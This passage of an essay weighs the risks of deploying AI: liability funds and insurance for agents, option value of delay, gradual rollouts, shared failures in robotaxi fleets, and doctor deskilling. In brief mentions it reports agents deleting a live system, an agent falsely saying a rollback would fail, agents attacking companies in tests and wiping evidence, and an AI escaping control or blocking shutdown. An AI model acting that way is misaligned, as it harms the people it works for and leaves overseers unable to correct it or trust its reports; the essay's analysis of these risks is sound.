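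Such a fund would suit automated cars well, because a crash has a definite time and place and the car records what happened. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, paying an average of $100,000 per crash, regardless of fault, would require a levy of about 7 cents a mile. The fund would also help people whom product liability does not cover, such as the airbag victim in the German commission's example.

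The same calculation can show that a service's price is too low to cover its expected harm. If one automated prescription renewal in 10,000 caused $200,000 of harm, the levy would have to be $20 per renewal, five times what Doctronic charges. If the rate were one in 100,000, the levy would be $2.

Medical AI would be a much harder case for a fund, because it is often impossible to identify the victims. When an AI system misses a cancer, no one knows whether a doctor would have found it in the same scan. Hansson imagines a similar case, in which 1,000 people are exposed to a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia from 1% to 1.5%. About 15 fall ill, but 10 would have done so anyway, and nobody can tell which. A fund could pay all 15 patients a third of their losses. The total would be right, but five people would get too little and ten would get money for an illness that the chemical didn't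 cause. If the rate of a more common cancer rose from 10% to 10.5%, a study of 1,000 people couldn't show that there were any victims.

A flat levy also gives a company little reason to improve, since careful and careless companies pay the same. Regulators could base the levy on each company's record instead. They would also have to decide whether the fund replaces lawsuits. The American vaccine scheme protects manufacturers from many claims, and a similar arrangement for AI could protect a company that had knowingly released a dangerous update. Still allowing lawsuits for recklessness and hidden defects would avoid this.

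### Proposals for AI agents

Koopman and Widen note that Europe's expert group on automated vehicles has called for a fair and effective way to compensate victims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from December 2026, covers software, so victims have to prove a defect but not negligence. The brief from Interface goes further for AI agents by proposing special insurance modelled on Britain's rules for cars. The insurer would pay the victim promptly, then recover the money from the company responsible.

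Interface would assign responsibility according to how independently an agent works, rated from one to five. The user would remain largely liable for an agent that does narrow tasks under close supervision. As agents make more of their own decisions, liability would shift to the developers and to the companies that build agents into their products. Amazon blamed an engineer's permissions after its agent deleted a live system. Under this approach, responsibility would have depended on how much control the engineer really had.

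Applying the British model to agents is harder than applying it to cars. A car is either driving itself or not, while an agent may act partly on a user's instructions and partly on its own, using tools from several companies. Insurers would also have to set premiums without knowing how often agents make severe errors, and might exclude the worst harms from their policies. Victims may also struggle to identify the agent responsible. A car that hits someone can usually be traced by its number plate, but a company whose files disappear may not know that an agent deleted them, or whose agent it was. Interface therefore wants developers to keep logs of what agents do and suggests giving each agent an identifier, so that victims can find the right insurer.

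## Harms that cannot be undone

Compensation works best for losses that money can repair. For other losses, the argument's fifth premise, that deploying now rules out no better option, becomes important. That premise is false if a company or government may later want to reverse its decision and can't. But people use "irreversible" to mean several different things, and not all of them count against deployment.

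A single harm is irreversible when nobody can restore what the victim lost. Death is always irreversible, but deleted data can sometimes be recovered, as in the Replit case, where the agent wrongly said that a rollback would not work. A deployment is irreversible when nobody can withdraw the system. A company can take its robotaxis off the road, but a developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't retrieve the copies that others have downloaded. The world changes irreversibly if humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its AI systems, because nobody could then correct the mistake.

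Whether a deployment can be reversed is a separate question from whether its harms can be. A city can withdraw robotaxis even though the deaths they cause are final, and a model that sorts holiday photos does little harm even if nobody can withdraw it. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every decision is irreversible in some sense, since even an afternoon spent playing tennis can't be recovered. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent too, but doesn't call for special precautions. Permanence often matters only because it makes a loss more serious. A risk balance that gives deaths their full weight already includes their finality and shouldn't count it again. An irreversible deployment raises a separate problem because it takes away the chance to act on what people learn later.

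### The value of keeping a choice open

The economists Arrow and Fisher analysed this problem for land development in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In Sunstein's account, their example is a choice between preserving a redwood forest and opening it to logging. If the owners preserve the forest, they can still cut it down if they later learn that the timber is worth more, but if they cut it down and then learn that people valued the forest more, it is too late to use that knowledge. Preserving the forest therefore has an extra benefit called option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The French economist Claude Henry published the same idea that year.

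The OECD calls this extra value quasi-option value and lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. It matters even to someone who cares only about the average result, because fear of risk is not one of the conditions.

Suppose an AI system has a 90% chance of being good, with a gain of 10 units, and a 10% chance of being bad, with a loss of 60. Waiting reduces the gain from a good system by 1 unit.

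| Choice | If the system is good | If it is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way to withdraw | +10 | −60 | +3 |
| Wait and learn which it is | +9 | 0 | +8.1 |
| Wait, learn nothing and deploy anyway | +9 | −60 | +2.1 |
| Deploy now and stop a bad system early | +10 | −5 | +8.5 |

Deploying now has a positive balance of 3 units, but waiting is worth more than twice as much if it reveals a bad system in time. If it reveals nothing, waiting only reduces the gain. If the developer can stop a bad system after a loss of 5, deploying now is better than waiting, even if waiting would provide perfect information. So the right choice depends on what people would learn by waiting and whether they could withdraw the system.

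Waiting to test a system can be better than deploying it irreversibly even if the tests are imperfect. If the tests never reject a good system, they only need to catch more than 15% of bad ones. If they catch half of the bad ones, waiting is still better unless they also reject more than about a quarter of the good ones. Withdrawal has to be much more reliable. If a failed attempt to stop a bad system means losing the full 60 units, attempts must succeed about 93% of the time for deploying with the option to withdraw to be better than waiting for perfect information.

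RAND's comparison of early and late release included only cars that were at least 10% safer than human drivers. It could therefore be used to estimate the harm from waiting, but not the benefit of discovering that a car was unsafe.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land, as Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value*. That assumption often fails for AI. Some information does arrive without deployment, for example when researchers invent better tests. But crash statistics come from cars on the road, and Utah can't learn how its prescription system performs without a doctor until it lets the system work without one.

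A small pilot can help if people can learn whether a system is good only by using it. Suppose the developer first deploys the system for a tenth of the planned activity and learns from that whether it is good. A bad system then causes a loss of at most 6, while a good one still gains 9.1, because only nine tenths of the activity had to wait. The average is about 7.6, much better than immediate full deployment without a way to withdraw. But the pilot limits the loss only if the harm stays within it. A robotaxi trial in one city can't cause crashes in another, but a superintelligence that escaped human control during a trial would endanger all of humanity.

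### Recalling faulty software

Car software is fairly easy to withdraw. A carmaker can often carry out a recall by sending its cars new software, and a robotaxi company can keep its cars in the depot. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road within a month of the crash in which one dragged a pedestrian. Its passengers could still drive or take a bus, so the city lost little.

A recall doesn't always fix the fault. Waymo's recall did not stop its cars from illegally passing school buses in Austin. Returning to the previous software version works only if that version didn't have the fault, and a company that doesn't understand the fault may have to choose between keeping the faulty cars on the road and stopping the whole service.

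Harm also continues while the company identifies the problem and responds. Suppose a faulty update causes one extra serious crash per million miles in a fleet of a million cars that each drive 100 miles a day, or 100 extra crashes a day. If the company recognises the pattern after five crashes, that takes little more than an hour. But if the rollback takes another day, about 105 crashes will have happened before it is complete.

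If the company had first installed the update in 1% of its cars, there would have been about one additional crash a day. Five crashes would have taken five days and the rollback another day, for a total of about six crashes. Releasing the update gradually would delay its benefits for the other 99% of cars by a few days, but would prevent about 99 serious crashes if the update was faulty.

### One fault in every copy

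Gradual release doesn't protect against faults that appear only under unusual conditions. A fleet may run safely for months until an event triggers the same software fault in every car. This is called a common-cause failure. Human drivers sometimes fail together too, for example on an icy road, but they don't all share one piece of software.

In 2024, Koopman and Widen warned that a power cut affecting traffic lights or an overloaded mobile network could disrupt hundreds of automated cars at once. On 20 December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped in the streets, adding to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a confirmation request to remote staff. So many requests came in at once that some cars had to wait for an answer.

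Waymo said its cars had crossed thousands of junctions that day where the traffic lights were out, so most individual decisions went well. The bottleneck was the remote staff who helped all the cars. A test of one car at one dark junction would not have revealed this problem, because the staff would have answered immediately. After an earthquake, a similar stoppage could delay ambulances.

An average can hide the risk of a rare but very large failure. Imagine two fleets that each cause an average of 10 deaths a year. In the first, the deaths come from separate crashes, so the total is close to 10 in most years. The second normally kills nobody but has a 1% chance each year of a shared failure that kills 1,000 people. The second fleet has about a 90% chance of causing no deaths in its first ten years, although its expected harm is the same.

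A regulator would therefore learn very little from watching such a fleet for another year. Engineers would have to identify what the cars share, such as a map, a network or a remote support centre, and test what happens when it fails. Using several suppliers also limits the damage. If two companies each ran half of the fleet and each had an independent 1% chance a year of a shared failure that killed 500 people, expected deaths would stay at 10 a year, but a disaster with 1,000 deaths would become very unlikely.

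### Doctors who get used to AI

Withdrawing an AI system also requires a working alternative. If doctors lose skill while they use AI, switching it off no longer restores the care that patients had before.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel in which AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how often doctors at Polish clinics found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, when working without AI. The rate fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced AI to 22.4% afterward. HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95% confidence interval for the drop as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and that doctors may have come to rely on the AI too much.

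With the AI on, the detection rate was 25.3%, according to Digitpatrox. The AI appears to raise detection by about 3 percentage points when compared with doctors who had got used to AI and then worked without it, but detection with the AI was still about 3 points lower than before it arrived. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, raises the concern on the same site that earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefits if doctors in their unassisted groups had already become weaker through using it.

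The fall may have other causes, such as changes in the clinics' patients or working conditions between the two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warns against blaming AI alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats such before-and-after studies as a signal that needs further testing, because they can't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

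Later studies found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after the AI was removed. The rates before and after the AI period no longer differed meaningfully once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' rates hardly changed, at 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after.

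This result is reassuring, but the trial was too small to rule out a meaningful loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the change after AI was removed includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a Japanese study of more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies a "reassuring signal". A September 2026 review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, concludes that research on the loss of skill is inconsistent. This evidence doesn't show that AI generally makes doctors worse, but a hospital that wants to be able to switch AI off should measure how well its doctors perform without it.

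### When the human baseline disappears

If doctors lose skill after relying on AI, a bad AI system can look good. Suppose doctors found growths in 28 of 100 patients before AI and in 34 with it, but now find them in only 22 without it. A faulty update then reduces the rate with AI to 25. Patients are worse off than before the hospital introduced AI, but switching it off would make things worse. The faulty system therefore has a positive risk balance compared with how the doctors now perform without AI. To notice the decline, the hospital needs a record of how its doctors performed before they used AI.

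The hospital could try to preserve its doctors' skills by having them work without AI in one examination out of ten. If this kept their unassisted rate at 28, the average across all patients would be 33.4 instead of 34, and the hospital could switch off a faulty system without its rate falling to 22. Nobody has shown that one examination in ten is enough, and the patients examined without AI would receive less effective examinations, so the hospital should tell them.

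Lost skills are easier to restore than a lost workforce. If a health service stops training radiologists because AI reads the scans, replacing them could take more than ten years. A company that has dismissed its bookkeepers may have nobody left who understands the accounts its AI agent keeps. Either organisation could switch the system off, but would have nobody to do the work. The German ethics commission had the same worry about people who stop practising driving.

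Dependence also weakens a regulator's threat to withdraw a licence. A system that was easy to withdraw at launch can become practically irreversible, even if its software never changes. If a city has sold its buses and most residents no longer drive, banning an unsafe robotaxi fleet could leave patients unable to reach a hospital. The regulator may then have to tolerate a risk it would have rejected before the city depended on the fleet.

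### Sunstein's precautionary principles

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Sunstein turns the idea of option value into a rule for regulators. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. He also proposes a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, under which it makes sense to take special precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic.

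The option can be something other than a financial contract. In his 2008 paper, Sunstein cites the judge Richard Posner, who described modest cuts in greenhouse gas emissions as buying an option to slow global warming more cheaply later. For AI, the equivalent of those cuts could be a slower release, regular tests of the shutdown procedure, or practice for the staff who would take over.

The principle justifies only limited sacrifices for safety. In the numerical example, being able to stop a bad system raises the value of immediate deployment from 3 to 8.5, so that ability is worth up to 5.5 units if waiting would reveal nothing. It is worth only 0.4 if waiting would reveal everything, because waiting is then already worth 8.1.

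Sunstein warns that any choice may cause irreversible losses. Reducing the use of fossil fuels can increase dependence on nuclear energy, which has its own lasting dangers, and money spent on reducing emissions cannot be recovered if the reductions turn out to be unnecessary. He thinks waiting to learn more makes sense only if little is lost in the meantime. Greenhouse gases build up during a delay, so the precaution against climate change is to act early. The precaution with AI is more often to delay, but a clinic without a doctor may have good reason to use a well-tested system before its patients get worse.

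He describes a second meaning of irreversible harm, the loss of something unique. People who mourn an extinct species don't regard it as interchangeable with money or another species. This suggests that a count of deaths would leave out part of what is lost if humanity died out, even for someone who cares mainly about people alive today. But being unique doesn't make something infinitely valuable or determine how much a regulator should spend on protecting it.

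Extinction would also leave nobody to learn from the failure. A company can recall a car after the first crash, but to prevent a superintelligence from killing everyone, researchers would have to learn enough beforehand, from theory and from weaker systems.

Permanent loss of control is harder to recognise at first because people would still be alive. Some of the agents that attacked outside companies during tests also wiped the evidence. An off switch is of little use if nobody knows when to press it, or if the system can stop people from pressing it.

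### Deaths during a delay are final too

Supporters of early deployment can reply that deaths during a delay are also irreversible. They are right about the harm to each person, since someone killed by a human driver while a safer car is awaiting approval has lost as much as someone killed by that car.

Suppose again that an automated system would save a net 50 lives a year in the imaginary region, but that there is also a 10% chance it has a hidden fault that would kill 1,000 people in one day. Delaying deployment for a year of testing would lead to 50 more deaths. If testing were certain to find the fault, and engineers could then fix it, the delay would prevent 100 expected deaths. If testing had only a 50% chance of finding the fault, the delay would prevent 50 expected deaths, and deploying now would be no better or worse than testing first. Deaths are irreversible under either choice,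 so irreversibility alone doesn't help the regulator decide.

A regulator that waits a year can still approve the system, but it cannot go back to waiting after an irreversible deployment. Keeping that choice open benefits the survivors, who can use what they have learned. It does not help the people who died because of the delay, so their deaths must count fully against waiting.

Delay can also remove options permanently. A patient with a few months to live can't use a treatment that arrives next year. A temporary ban may become permanent, or the engineers who could have built a safer system may leave the field. A regulator who ignores these possibilities makes the same mistake as a developer who assumes that a system will be easy to withdraw.

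Delay and deployment differ most when the possible harm is extinction. People die while the world waits for better medicine, but the survivors can still change their minds about AI, which nobody can do after extinction. How long a delay this justifies depends partly on whether future generations count, as they did in Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste". But even someone who counts only people alive today has a reason to prefer delay, because it can still be corrected, provided that waiting is likely to teach them something.
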